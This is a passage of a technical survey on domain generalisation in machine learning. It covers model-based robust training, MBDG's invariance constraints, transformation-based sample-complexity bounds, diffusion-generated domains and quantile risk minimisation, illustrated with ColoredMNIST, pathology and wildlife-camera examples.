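| 4 | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 3.50 |
| Unlimited (causal) | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each predictor is the best of the three for the largest shift its $\gamma$ covers, and the causal predictor is the worst for a shift of 1.

This is an optimality guarantee over an explicit set of shifts, and IRM has no such guarantee. The guarantee requires linear equations and shifts that add to the variables without changing how they influence one another. The training data determine which directions of shift are covered, but the user has to supply $\gamma$, and data from the training hospitals cannot show how much the next hospital will differ. If the training hospitals vary in their staining but all use the same scanner, no value of $\gamma$ covers a new scanner.

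## Learning how domains differ

Anchor regression describes a new domain by adding a shift to linear equations. A new scanner changes images in less regular ways. It may sharpen edges, saturate dark areas and alter pale colours more than strong ones. Model-based methods represent such changes by a function that takes an image from one hospital and returns an image of the same tissue as another hospital would have recorded it. When there is no formula for this function, they learn it from data. They then train a predictor to handle the images it produces.

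### Training against natural variation

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, started from adversarial training, which defends image classifiers against tiny malicious changes to the pixels. For each training image, adversarial training looks for the small perturbation that increases the loss most, and then updates the network on the perturbed image. Robey and colleagues replaced the perturbation with a model of natural variation $G(x,\delta)$, in which the parameter $\delta$ might set how much snow falls on a picture of a road sign. The network's weights $w$ should solve

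$$\min_w\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(G(x,\delta),\,y;\,w\big)\Big].$$

If $G(x,\delta)=x+\delta$ and $\delta$ is small, this is ordinary adversarial training. For rotations, $G$ multiplies the image coordinates by a rotation matrix and $\delta$ is the angle. There is no formula for adding snow to a photograph, so for weather the method learns $G$ from two unlabelled collections, one of sunny scenes and one of snowy scenes. The collections need not show the same places, because $G$ only has to turn random sunny images, with random values of $\delta$, into images distributed like the snowy ones.

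Finding the worst $\delta$ exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so the paper offers three approximations. Model-based robust training tries $k$ random values and keeps those with the highest loss. Model-based adversarial training takes $k$ steps of gradient ascent on the loss with respect to $\delta$. Model-based data augmentation skips the search and trains on random variations. One can also chain two models to cover snow and poor contrast at once, or reuse a model on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

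Learning $G$ this way requires unlabelled images of the new condition, so snow is not an unseen domain here. The objective is also stricter than worst-case risk, because it uses the worst condition for each image separately. If a network misreads half of the signs in snow and the other half in fog, its worst-case error over the two conditions is 50%, but its average per-image worst-case error is 100%.

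A year later, Robey and colleagues changed both features in model-based domain generalisation (MBDG), which learns $G$ from the training domains alone and returns to the worst case over whole domains. MBDG also adds the invariance requirement.

### Two assumptions about how domains arise

MBDG assumes an underlying pair $(X,Y)$, an image and its label before any hospital has influenced the image. A domain transformation model $G(x,e)$ turns the image $x$ into the form it would have in domain $e$. The theory then rests on two assumptions:

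- *Transformation.* In every domain $e$, the inputs $X^e$ have the same distribution as $G(X,e)$.
- *Labels.* The transformation leaves the label probabilities of each image unchanged:

$$P(Y^e=y\mid X^e=G(x,e))=P(Y=y\mid X=x)\quad\text{for all } x,\,y,\,e.$$

The transformation assumption excludes very little by itself. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, point to a theorem by Yann Brenier which implies that, under mild conditions, for any two distributions of inputs, some function turns one into the other. Most of the restriction therefore comes from the label assumption. A scanner so blurred that a tumour and a benign growth produced identical images would violate it, because the same image would need two different label probabilities.

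Robey and colleagues describe their setting as covariate shift, but the equation above is a different condition. The usual definition of covariate shift compares the label probabilities of the *same* image in two domains, whereas the equation compares those of an image and its transformed version. For example, in the +90% domain of ColoredMNIST, a red 7 has label 1 with probability 96% and a green 7 with probability 25%. Suppose $(X,Y)$ comes from this domain and $G$ swaps red and green. Every red 7 becomes a green 7 and keeps its label, so a green 7 now has label 1 with probability 96%. This is a concept shift by the usual definition, even though the label assumption holds exactly.

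The swapped domain is the −90% test domain, because colour now agrees with the label 10% of the time. Robey and colleagues write that ColoredMNIST does not fulfil their assumptions, but it satisfies their equation between these two domains. The +80% domain is harder to produce, because that would require swapping the colour of one image in eight at random, and $G(x,e)$ has no randomness.

If one hospital's images are all red and another's are all green, the hospitals share no inputs on which to compare label probabilities, as the usual definition of covariate shift requires. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that, for distribution shift in general, a change in the probability of the label given the input is ill-defined where domains do not share inputs. The label assumption is still meaningful, since it links each red image to a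 green counterpart, but checking it requires knowing which green image is the counterpart.

### From a worst case to a constraint

The two assumptions allow Robey and colleagues to remove the maximum over unseen domains in three steps.

1. *Move every domain onto the same data.* Under the assumptions, $(X^e,Y^e)$ has the same distribution as $(G(X,e),Y)$. The risk in domain $e$ is therefore $R^e(f)=\mathbb E[\ell(f(G(X,e)),Y)]$, and the domain now appears only inside $G$.
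2. *Consider only G-invariant predictors.* These satisfy $f(G(x,e))=f(x)$ for every domain $e$ and almost every $x$.
3. *Substitute.* For such a predictor, $R^e(f)=\mathbb E[\ell(f(X),Y)]$ in every domain. The risks are all equal, so their maximum is simply this one number, written $R(f)$.

What remains is a problem with a single risk and a set of constraints:

$$P^\star=\min_f\ R(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)=f(G(x,e))\ \text{ for almost every } x \text{ and every } e\in\mathcal E_{\text{all}}.$$

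The argument would fail under the usual definition of covariate shift. In the colour example, a green 7's probability would then stay at 25% in the new domain, but step 1 assigns it 96%, the probability of the red 7 it came from.

The restriction in step 2 may exclude the best predictor. It does not do so for the +90% and −90% domains, because the digit rule is invariant to colour and no rule beats its 75% accuracy in both. But suppose that tissue has one of three shades. At one hospital, healthy tissue has shade 1 and tumours have shade 2. A second hospital stains everything one shade darker, so healthy tissue has shade 2 and tumours have shade 3. A G-invariant predictor must make the same prediction for shades 1 and 2, and also for shades 2 and 3, so it must ignore shade. If half of the images contain tumour, its error is 50%. A predictor that answers "healthy" for shade 1, "tumour" for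 shade 3 and guesses at random for shade 2 has an error of only 25% at each hospital. $P^\star$, the lowest worst-case risk among G-invariant predictors, can therefore be well above the lowest among all predictors.

### The margin and the multipliers

No training procedure can make a network's predictions exactly equal on every pair of images. Robey and colleagues therefore allow a small average change, up to a margin $\gamma$ (unrelated to the $\gamma$ of anchor regression):

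$$P^\star(\gamma)=\min_f\ R(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal L^e(f)=\mathbb E\big[d\big(f(X),f(G(X,e))\big)\big]\le\gamma\quad\text{for every } e.$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two lists of predicted probabilities. The experiments use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the lists are identical, so $\gamma=0$ restores the original problem. The default margin is $\gamma=0.025$. By a standard inequality, if the average KL divergence is 0.025, the average probability given to the correct label differs by at most about 11 percentage points between the original and the transformed images. The predicted label may change on more than 11% of images, because a move from 51% to 49% can flip it.

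The next step turns the constraints into part of the objective. The Lagrangian adds each constraint to the risk with a multiplier $\lambda(e)\ge 0$:

$$\Lambda(f,\lambda)=R(f)+\sum_e\lambda(e)\,\big[\mathcal L^e(f)-\gamma\big].$$

With infinitely many domains, an integral replaces the sum. If a predictor violates the constraint for some domain, increasing that domain's multiplier raises $\Lambda$ without limit, so $P^\star(\gamma)$ is the minimum over predictors of the maximum of $\Lambda$ over multipliers. The dual problem reverses the order. It minimises $\Lambda$ over predictors for each choice of multipliers, then maximises this minimum over the multipliers. The advantage is that the search for a predictor no longer has constraints.

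In a convex problem, the two orders give the same value if some predictor satisfies every constraint with room to spare. A constant predictor does so here, since $G$ cannot change its output. The problem is convex over functions but not over the weights of a neural network, so restricting $f$ to networks may open a gap between the two values. Robey and colleagues bound this gap by assuming that, for every allowed predictor, there is a network whose outputs differ from the predictor's by at most $\epsilon$ on average.

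### What Theorem 5.3 bounds

In practice the expectations become averages over $N$ examples, and the constraints cover only the training domains. Let $\hat D$ be the value of the resulting dual problem. Theorem 5.3 states that, with any chosen probability below 1,

$$|P^\star-\hat D|\ \le\ L\gamma\;+\;\epsilon k\,\big(1+\|\lambda^\star_{\text{pert}}\|_{1}\big)\;+\;O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

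| Term | What it measures | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| $L\gamma$ | The effect of tolerating small changes in the prediction | A wide margin, or a risk that falls quickly as the margin widens |
| $\epsilon k\,(1+\lVert\lambda^\star_{\text{pert}}\rVert_1)$ | The effect of using networks instead of all functions | An inflexible network, or constraints that cost much accuracy |
| $O(\sqrt{\log N/N})$ | Sampling error | Few examples, or a class of networks with high capacity |

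The constant $k$ limits how fast the loss and $d$ can change as the predictions change. $\lambda^\star_{\text{pert}}$ contains the best multipliers for a slightly stricter set of constraints, and its norm is their total size. The proof combines one inequality for each term. (A restatement in the appendix replaces the middle term with a simpler one, but the proof there arrives at the term above.)

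The sampling term depends on the VC dimension of the networks, the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. With 400,000 images, roughly the size of Camelyon17-WILDS, and a VC dimension of one million, the explicit formula in the proof gives a value more than 11 times the largest possible loss. Bounds of this type are often that loose for large networks, so the theorem shows which quantities matter but does not give a usable number. The theorem also requires $d$ to be bounded and to change smoothly. The KL divergence meets these conditions only if the predicted probabilities stay above some fixed positive level.

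Neither quantity on the left is the error of a trained network at a new hospital. $\hat D$ contains constraints only for the training domains, yet no term on the right depends on the number or variety of those domains.

### The algorithm

Before training the predictor, Robey and colleagues train MUNIT (multimodal unsupervised image-to-image translation) on the pooled images from all training domains. MUNIT encodes an image as two lists of numbers, a content code and a style code, and rebuilds the image from them. A second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, while MUNIT learns to generate images that are hard to tell apart from real ones. Combining one image's content code with a different style code should then give a realistic picture of the same object under different conditions. MBDG uses random style codes in place of the domain $e$.

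Algorithm 1 then repeats the following steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled images $x_j$ from the pooled training domains.
2. For each image, keep the content code, draw a new style code from a normal distribution and generate the transformed image $\tilde x_j$.
3. Compute the average loss on the original images, and the average KL divergence between the predictions for $x_j$ and $\tilde x_j$. Call this divergence the change.
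4. Update the network's weights by one gradient step on the loss plus $\lambda$ times the change.
5. Add $\eta\,(\text{change}-\gamma)$ to the multiplier $\lambda$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and set $\lambda$ to zero if the result is negative.

With the default step size of 0.05 and margin of 0.025, a change of 0.225 raises the multiplier by 0.01 per round, or by 1 over a hundred rounds. The weight on invariance therefore keeps growing until the predictions change by no more than the margin. If the change falls to 0.005, the multiplier shrinks by 0.001 per round, and accuracy on the original images regains relative weight.

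The algorithm departs from the theory in several places. It uses the training images in place of the underlying images $X$, which are unavailable. It also uses one multiplier instead of one per domain, so it controls only the average change across styles. If one style in a hundred cut the predicted probability of tumour from 99% to 12% and the rest had no effect, the average KL divergence would be about 0.02, which is within the margin. The convergence theorem assumes that each weight update brings $\Lambda$ close to its lowest possible value, which a single gradient step does not ensure. The learned $G$ is also an approximation, and Robey and colleagues do not expect it to capture all the variation in unseen domains.

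### Data augmentation and fixed penalties

A simpler use of $G$ is data augmentation, which adds the transformed images to the training set with their original labels. This encourages correct predictions on the transformed images but does not require an image and its transformed version to get the same prediction. Suppose $G$ gives each ColoredMNIST digit a random colour. Colour agrees with the label on 85% of the original images and 50% of the recoloured ones, or 67.5% of the combined set, so it is still somewhat informative. The best predictor on the combined set gives label 1 a probability of 86% for a red 7 and 59% for a green one. It chooses the same label for both, but its predictions change under recolouring by about 0.095 on average, nearly four times MBDG's default margin. An exactly $G$-invariant predictor would give 75% to both.

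MBDG also needs no label for a transformed image, since its constraint compares the network's predictions on the original and transformed images. It is still vulnerable to a faulty $G$. If $G$ erases a tumour, augmentation teaches the network to call healthy tissue a tumour, while MBDG teaches it to give both images the same answer, which may be just as harmful.

Another option is to keep the term for the change in prediction but fix its weight in advance. In a convex problem, setting the weight to the optimal multiplier would give the same solution. But that weight depends on the dataset, and the user has to find it by trial, whereas $\gamma$ directly limits how much predictions may vary. Robey and colleagues compared MBDG with both alternatives on ColoredMNIST, and MBDG had the highest average accuracy. Their fixed-penalty version also added the transformed images to the training loss,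 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of an adjustable multiplier.

### Comparison with invariant risk minimisation

IRM and MBDG both aim at invariance, but they learn it from different evidence.

| | IRM | MBDG |
|---|---|---|
| What stays constant | The best classifier on the learned features | The prediction for an image and its transformed versions |
| What the user must know | Which domain each training example came from | A formula for $G$, or varied enough images to learn one |
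| What training learns | Features and a classifier | $G$ first, then the predictor |
| Which shifts the theory covers | Changes that leave the relation between the invariant features and the label intact | Changes that $G$ can produce without altering the label |
| What misleads it | Spurious features that vary too little between training domains | A $G$ that misses a change or removes a real sign of the label |

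On ColoredMNIST, IRM can reject colour because colour's agreement with the label falls from 90% to 80% between the training domains. MBDG rejects colour because MUNIT can recolour a digit while preserving its shape. MBDG doesn't use the difference in agreement, so it would reject colour even with only one training domain.

Now suppose that colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in both training domains. IRM would keep colour, since one classifier would be best in both, while MBDG would still discard it. Discarding colour is better if its link to the label reverses in the next domain, but worse if colour is a real sign of disease, as with some laboratory stains that turn tissue brown only where a particular protein is present. MUNIT learns without labels, so it can't distinguish these cases, and the user has to judge whether the styles it learns are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

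*LieAugmenter* (2025) instead learns which transformations to treat as symmetries by training them together with the predictor on the prediction task. It criticises earlier methods that only encourage transformed inputs to resemble the observed ones. MUNIT is trained in that earlier way. Task loss can also mislead, because recolouring the ColoredMNIST digits makes the training labels harder to predict, so a criterion based on training loss would count against treating colour as irrelevant.

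### How much data known transformations require

Montasser and colleagues study the same kind of shift without requiring invariance. Their learner receives examples from one distribution $\mathcal D$, a class $\mathcal H$ of predictors and a collection $\mathcal T$ of transformations that preserve labels. Its goal is a predictor whose largest error over all the transformed distributions is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

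$$\sup_{T\in\mathcal T}\operatorname{err}(\hat h,T(\mathcal D))\ \le\ \mathrm{OPT}_\infty+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{OPT}_\infty=\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \sup_{T\in\mathcal T}\operatorname{err}(h,T(\mathcal D)).$$

If the transformations are known, the learner can apply each of them to the training examples and choose the predictor whose highest error across the transformations is lowest. It needs enough examples for these measured errors to be reliable. In ordinary learning theory, that number depends on the VC dimension of $\mathcal H$, which is the size of the largest set of points that predictors in $\mathcal H$ can label in every possible way. The rules "positive above a threshold" on a line have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give one point either label but cannot label the left of two points positive and the right one negative. A class with a higher VC dimension can fit more accidental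 patterns, so it needs more data.

Here the errors must be accurate for every combination of a predictor and a transformation. Applying $T$ and then $h$ is itself a predictor on the original inputs, written $h\circ T$, and $\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T$ is the class of all such combinations. Montasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, a sample of the following size is enough:

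$$m=O\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{vc}(\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T)+\log(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Combining the classes can greatly increase the sample size needed for learning. For any number $k$, there are cases in which $\mathcal H$ has VC dimension 1 but $\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T$ has VC dimension at least $k$, and every learner that must return a member of $\mathcal H$ needs a sample that grows in proportion to the larger dimension. In other cases, the combined class is no larger than $\mathcal H$, even with infinitely many transformations. This happens when predictors begin with an arbitrary linear layer and the transformations are linear, as rotations are, because a transformation followed by that layer is another linear layer. Montasser and colleagues list convolutional networks among their examples, but a convolutional layer allows only certain matrices, so the argument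 does not carry over directly.

For a finite collection, the VC dimension rises by at most a term proportional to $\log|\mathcal T|$. Going from a thousand transformations to a million only doubles that term. If the learner had to collect data from each new distribution separately, the amount of data needed would grow in proportion to the number of distributions. The learner needs less data because it knows the transformations, and the bound has no term for errors in learning them. When $\mathcal T$ consists of neural networks, the available bound grows with the combined parameters and depth of the predictor and transformation networks. A richer collection also tends to raise $\mathrm{OPT}_\infty$, because one predictor has to handle more conditions.

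The same paper shows that augmentation is enough if some predictor in the class has no errors under any transformation. The learner can then add every transformed copy to the training set and run ordinary ERM once. Otherwise, ERM minimises the average error over transformations, which may leave the largest error high. If the collection $\mathcal T$ of transformations is finite, the learner can instead run ERM repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the transformations on which the previous predictors did badly, and then answer with a randomly chosen predictor from the series. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the theorem uses $8\ln|\mathcal T|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, or nearly 3,700 training runs for 100 transformations and a tolerance of 10 percentage points.

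This procedure can fail when the collection of transformations is infinite. Suppose the only input is the number 5, its label is negative, and the transformations add 1, 2, 3 and so on. If ERM is trained on shifts of up to 100, it may return the rule "positive above 105", which fits all the training data but is wrong for every larger shift.

Sometimes the user can list possible transformations but does not know which of them a single predictor can handle. Minimising the worst case then gives poor results. If there are three transformations and every predictor has an error of 49% on one of them, a predictor with errors of 49% on all three ties with one that has errors of 1%, 1% and 49%. Montasser and colleagues instead propose choosing the predictor that has a measured error of at most $\varepsilon$ on as many transformations as possible. They prove that if any predictor in the class has a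 true error of at most $\varepsilon/3$ on $k$ transformations, the chosen predictor has a true error of at most $3\varepsilon$ on at least $k$. The required sample size again depends on $\operatorname{vc}(\mathcal H\circ\mathcal T)$. A further inequality bounds the error on each transformation separately. With $\varepsilon=3\%$ and a measured error of 3%, for example, the true error is at most about 5.7%. The user can therefore see which of the listed transformations the predictor handles, but the guarantee does not cover transformations missing from the list.

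### Diffusion models as the transformation

Since MBDG, researchers have used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to produce new domains. *Test-Time Modification* (2025) describes the common pattern as $G(x,t)$, where $t$ is a text prompt that describes the target domain. MUNIT in MBDG learns about shifts only from the training domains, whereas a diffusion model trained on web images may have learned from thousands of pictures of snowy streets. It can therefore produce conditions that no training domain contains. But someone has to think of the condition and describe it, and the web data may already include images much like those in the supposedly unseen domain.

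Most of these methods use the generated images for augmentation. Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*, generated images that lie between pairs of training domains and then trained with ERM. *PAPT++* (2026) searches for generated images that are difficult for the classifier but keep their meaning. These aims conflict because the easiest way to make an image difficult is to destroy what the label refers to. *Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble* (2025) applies a sequence of image transformations of varying strength. It does not try to reproduce the target shift, which it describes as infeasible without target data. This aim is too weak for MBDG's theory, which requires the actual $G$.

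Work on medical scans comes closer to G-invariance. *Counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) pairs each real image with a generated version of how it would look in another domain, such as on a different scanner, and trains a network to represent the two alike. This requirement is imposed on the features before any diagnostic labels are used. An extended study, *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024), tested the method on five datasets of chest X-rays and mammograms. The method outperformed standard contrastive learning, which uses generic changes to the image, most notably for scanners that were rare in the training set. Those scanners still appeared in training, so that gain does not show generalisation to unseen domains, but the method also did better on external datasets.

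*Test-Time Modification* proposes the opposite, transforming each new image back towards the training domain so that the classifier need not change. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) also aims to help already-trained networks, using diffusion to undo an unknown transformation from a continuous family such as rotations. Neither method needs to anticipate every domain during training, but an error in the generated image affects the diagnosis directly.

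A diffusion model may be more useful for adding information about the domain than for removing it. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) adds this information to the classifier's input. In a control experiment, it grouped diffusion features by their true domain and attached each group's average to the image features. This gave a 3% improvement over the strongest competing method on OfficeHome, a standard benchmark. A G-invariant predictor could not use such information, because its output cannot depend on the domain.

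*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) tested whether invariance learned on small changes extends to larger ones. Networks were trained on three-dimensional shapes with small transformations, then tested on a separate range of larger ones. None of the networks had major difficulty with changes of scale in either range. However, scaling is a simple, exactly known transformation, unlike a change of scanner.

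A learned $G$ can be partly tested before use. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) lists three standard tests for generated counterfactuals. *Composition* checks that requesting no change returns the original image. *Reversibility* checks that changing an image and then changing it back also returns the original. *Effectiveness* checks that the requested change appears. None of these tests the label assumption. A generator could pass all three even if it turned tumours into healthy tissue whenever it changed the scanner, and restored them when it changed the scanner back.

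## Treating domains as random draws

A learned transformation model helps only if the next hospital differs from the training hospitals in a way the model can produce. Another approach assumes nothing about how hospitals differ. It treats the training hospitals and the next one as random draws from the same population and aims to guarantee, with a given confidence, that a classifier works in at least a given share of hospitals.

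### Patients as domains

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, treat domains as random draws. Their application was flow cytometry, which measures physical and chemical properties of single blood cells. Before diagnosing leukaemia, a pathologist has to pick out the relevant cells by drawing boundaries on a series of scatter plots. Each patient is a domain because measurements vary between patients for biological and technical reasons. Laboratories keep hand-labelled records of past patients, which can serve as training data. The two-stage model draws a patient at random, then draws cells at random from that patient. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, credit this model to Baxter's work from 1997 and 2000.

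The goal is a low average risk, $\mathbb E_{e\sim Q}[R^e(f)]$, where $Q$ is the distribution over domains. The predictor may use all of the new patient's unlabelled cells before it labels any, so the new patient is not strictly an unseen domain. For this reason, *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places the method between domain adaptation and domain generalisation.

Unlabelled data can help a great deal. In ColoredMNIST, the colour and the digit point to the same label in 70% of images in the +90% domain, 65% in the +80% domain and 30% in the −90% domain, and these shares can be measured without labels. If colour agrees with the label with probability $p$, the share is $0.25+0.5p$. A predictor that had learned this relation could infer that $p$ is 10% in the test domain, reverse the colour rule and reach 90% accuracy, although no fixed rule beats 75% in all three domains.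 Blanchard and colleagues prove more generally that if a domain's input distribution determines the probability of each label given the input, then the best predictor that uses both the input and that distribution is optimal in almost every new domain. The relation would be hard to learn from ColoredMNIST's two training domains, however, because shares of 70% and 65% are weak evidence about what to do when the share is 30%.

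The bound compares the average training loss with the average loss over new domains. For $N$ domains with $n$ examples each, one part of the bound shrinks as $n$ grows, and another shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. With ten patients as the domains, $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.32 however many cells the laboratory measures. In the experiment, which used ten people for training and 25 for testing, the method mislabelled 2.29% of test cells, compared with 2.32% for a classifier trained on the pooled data.

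A low average error can hide domains where the classifier fails. An average of 25% could mean 25% error in every domain, or no errors in three quarters of domains and 100% error in the rest. A hospital deciding whether to install a classifier needs to know how likely the error is to be high on its own patients.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a laboratory has finished training a classifier and tests it at $n$ further hospitals, chosen at random. The classifier passes at a hospital if its error rate there is at most 10%. Let $p$ be the share of all hospitals at which it would pass. The chance that it passes at all $n$ is $p^n$, which is below 5% whenever $p$ is below $0.05^{1/n}$. If it does pass at all $n$, the laboratory can therefore state with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least $0.05^{1/n}$.

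| Hospitals tested, all passed | Share of all hospitals that pass, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 5% |
| 3 | at least 37% |
| 10 | at least 74% |
| 59 | at least 95% |
| 299 | at least 99% |

If three of the five hospitals in Camelyon17-WILDS supply the training data, passing at the other two supports only the claim that the model would pass at 22% or more of hospitals. Supporting the same claim for 95% of hospitals takes 59 test hospitals if the model passes at all of them, and 93 if it fails at one.

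This argument uses no theory of images, networks or shifts, but it depends heavily on how the laboratory picks the hospitals. Ten hospitals that belong to one company and share a type of scanner may provide little more evidence than one. Hospitals that volunteer for a study may differ from those that don't, and a new scanner released next year changes the population. Each hospital also has to supply enough labelled images to measure the error rate there.

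The classifier must be fixed before the test. If the laboratory tries 20 classifiers and keeps one that passes everywhere, the chance that a bad one passes is up to 20 times as high, and a claim about 95% of hospitals takes 117 tests. Training chooses among infinitely many classifiers, so a bound based on the training hospitals themselves needs a way to count how many of those classifiers really differ.

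### Quantile risk minimisation

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, build the share of domains into the training objective. They argue that average risk gives too little protection, while the worst case over all possible domains leads to needlessly cautious predictors. Their objective lies between the two:

$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e\sim Q}\big[R^e(f)\le t\big]\ \ge\ \alpha .$$

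The smallest such $t$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the predictor's risk over domains. With $\alpha=0.5$ it is the median risk, and with $\alpha=1$ it is the worst case, apart from domains that have probability zero. Suppose one classifier has an error rate of 20% at every hospital, and another has 5% at 92% of hospitals and 60% at the rest. With $\alpha=0.90$ the second classifier is better by this objective, because its quantile is 5% and the first's is 20%. With $\alpha=0.95$ the first is better, because the second's quantile is 60%. The user has to decide what share of bad outcomes is tolerable, which is a question a hospital can discuss.

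The true distribution of risks is unknown, so the practical algorithm, empirical quantile risk minimisation (EQRM), estimates it from the risks in the training domains. It places a smooth bump on each training risk and adds the bumps up. The estimated distribution has a tail beyond the largest training risk, which allows for new domains that are worse than any in training. A simpler version fits a single Gaussian, whose $\alpha$-quantile is the mean of the training risks plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The multiple grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, so minimising the quantile forces the training risks to become equal. V-REx also pushes them towards equality, by penalising their variance.

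On ColoredMNIST, the colour rule's training error rates have a mean of 15% and a sample standard deviation of 7.1 points, while the digit rule's are both 25%. With the Gaussian version, the digit rule has the lower quantile once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.92. This threshold is calculated from two domains and assumes a Gaussian distribution, so it is not a real probability. The colour rule's error in the test domain is 90%, about ten standard deviations above its training mean.

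*The bound.* Let $q_\alpha(f)$ be the true quantile and $\hat q_\alpha(f)$ the estimate from $m$ domains with $n$ examples each. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every predictor $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\big|\,q_{\alpha-\epsilon_2}(f)-\hat q_\alpha(f)\,\big|\le\epsilon_1 .$$

The error $\epsilon_1$ vanishes as $n$ grows, and $\epsilon_2$ vanishes as $m$ grows. If $\epsilon_2$ is 0.10, a risk level that appears to hold in 95% of domains may hold in only about 85%, and more images from the same hospitals do not reduce $\epsilon_2$. The theorem does not assume any particular type of shift, such as covariate shift, though its detailed version depends on the class of predictors and their possible risk distributions. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is tight only with many domains, and that with few domains $\alpha$ still controls how cautious the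 predictor is but has a less precise meaning.

*Recovering the causal predictor.* As $\alpha$ approaches 1, EQRM converges to the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is the same in every domain. This requires that at least one predictor in the class has equal risks, and that the method smooths the risk distribution in certain ways. A second theorem gives conditions under which the limit is the causal predictor:

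- The target is a linear function of the observed inputs plus noise, $Y=\beta^\top X+N$.
- The predictors are linear and the loss is squared error.
- The causal weights $\beta$ have the same risk in every domain.
- No other weights have a risk that differs from the causal risk by the same amount in every training domain, with that amount zero or negative.

The last condition nearly restates the conclusion, so the useful part is the examples of interventions that satisfy it. The third condition fails when label noise varies, and EQRM then has the same weakness as V-REx.

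Eastwood and colleagues tested the theory on a version of the three-variable example in which only the noise in $X_2$ varies. $X_1$ has variance 1, and $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance 2. Using 1,000 domains, they found that as $\alpha$ approached 1, the weights moved towards those of the causal predictor, which are 1 on $X_1$ and 0 on $X_2$. The causal predictor has a mean squared error of 2 in every domain. In a domain where the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1, the best predictor from both inputs has an error of only 2/3. If that same predictor is used in other domains, its error stays below 2 until the noise variance reaches 4. A high $\alpha$ therefore triples the error in an ordinary domain to reduce it in rare domains where $X_2$ is much noisier.

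On the ColoredMNIST test domain, EQRM reached 71.4% accuracy, close to V-REx at 71.6%, IRM at 69.7% and a network trained on grey images at 72.1%. All these figures depend on an initial period of ordinary training. When training started from random weights, EQRM reached 53.4% and V-REx 55.2%.

The wildlife photographs in WILDS are a better test of the quantile idea because this version has 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. The table gives the loss on the test cameras.

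| Training method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.50$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.90$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

The settings $\alpha=0.90$ and $\alpha=0.99$ each do best at their own quantile, as intended, but lower settings do not. Training with $\alpha=0.50$ gave a worse median than training with 0.90, and training with $\alpha=0.25$ gave a median of 2.70, far worse than ERM. EQRM also beats ERM on average, which is odd because ERM is designed to optimise the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few, or that the test cameras are not drawn from the same distribution as the training cameras, since WILDS tends to choose harder domains for testing.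 The second explanation would mean that EQRM's main assumption fails on this benchmark.

On a dataset of molecules with over 40,000 test domains, ERM had the lowest average loss. EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ lowered the 99% quantile only from 0.49 to 0.46, but cut the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16. The domains average 3.6 molecules each, so the worst loss may reflect only a few molecules. (The quantiles listed for IRM on this dataset repeat those from the wildlife photographs, and the lowest exceeds IRM's mean loss, so they appear to be a copying error.) On five standard image datasets, EQRM averaged 64.1% accuracy and ERM 63.3%, but each dataset has only four or six domains, which is too few to measure a 90% quantile.

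### How many domains a learner needs

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) defines a quantity that gives a simple count of domains, which the bound for quantile risk does not. A user chooses an error threshold $\tau$, such as 30%, and a margin $\Delta$, such as 10 percentage points. A classifier passes in a domain if its error is below $\tau-\Delta$, here 20%, and fails if its error is above $\tau$. If the error is between the two, the result is undecided.

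A class of classifiers *shatters* a set of domains if, for every subset of those domains, some classifier in the class passes in every domain in the subset and fails in all the others. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The four classifiers below shatter a set of two hospitals.

| Classifier | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
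| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% |

Passing at A does not determine whether a classifier passes at B, because classifiers 1 and 2 both pass at A but only classifier 1 passes at B. Without classifier 2, every classifier in the class that passes at A would also pass at B. The class would then no longer shatter the pair, and the dimension would fall from 2 to 1. The dimension therefore measures how independently performance can vary across domains, regardless of why it varies.

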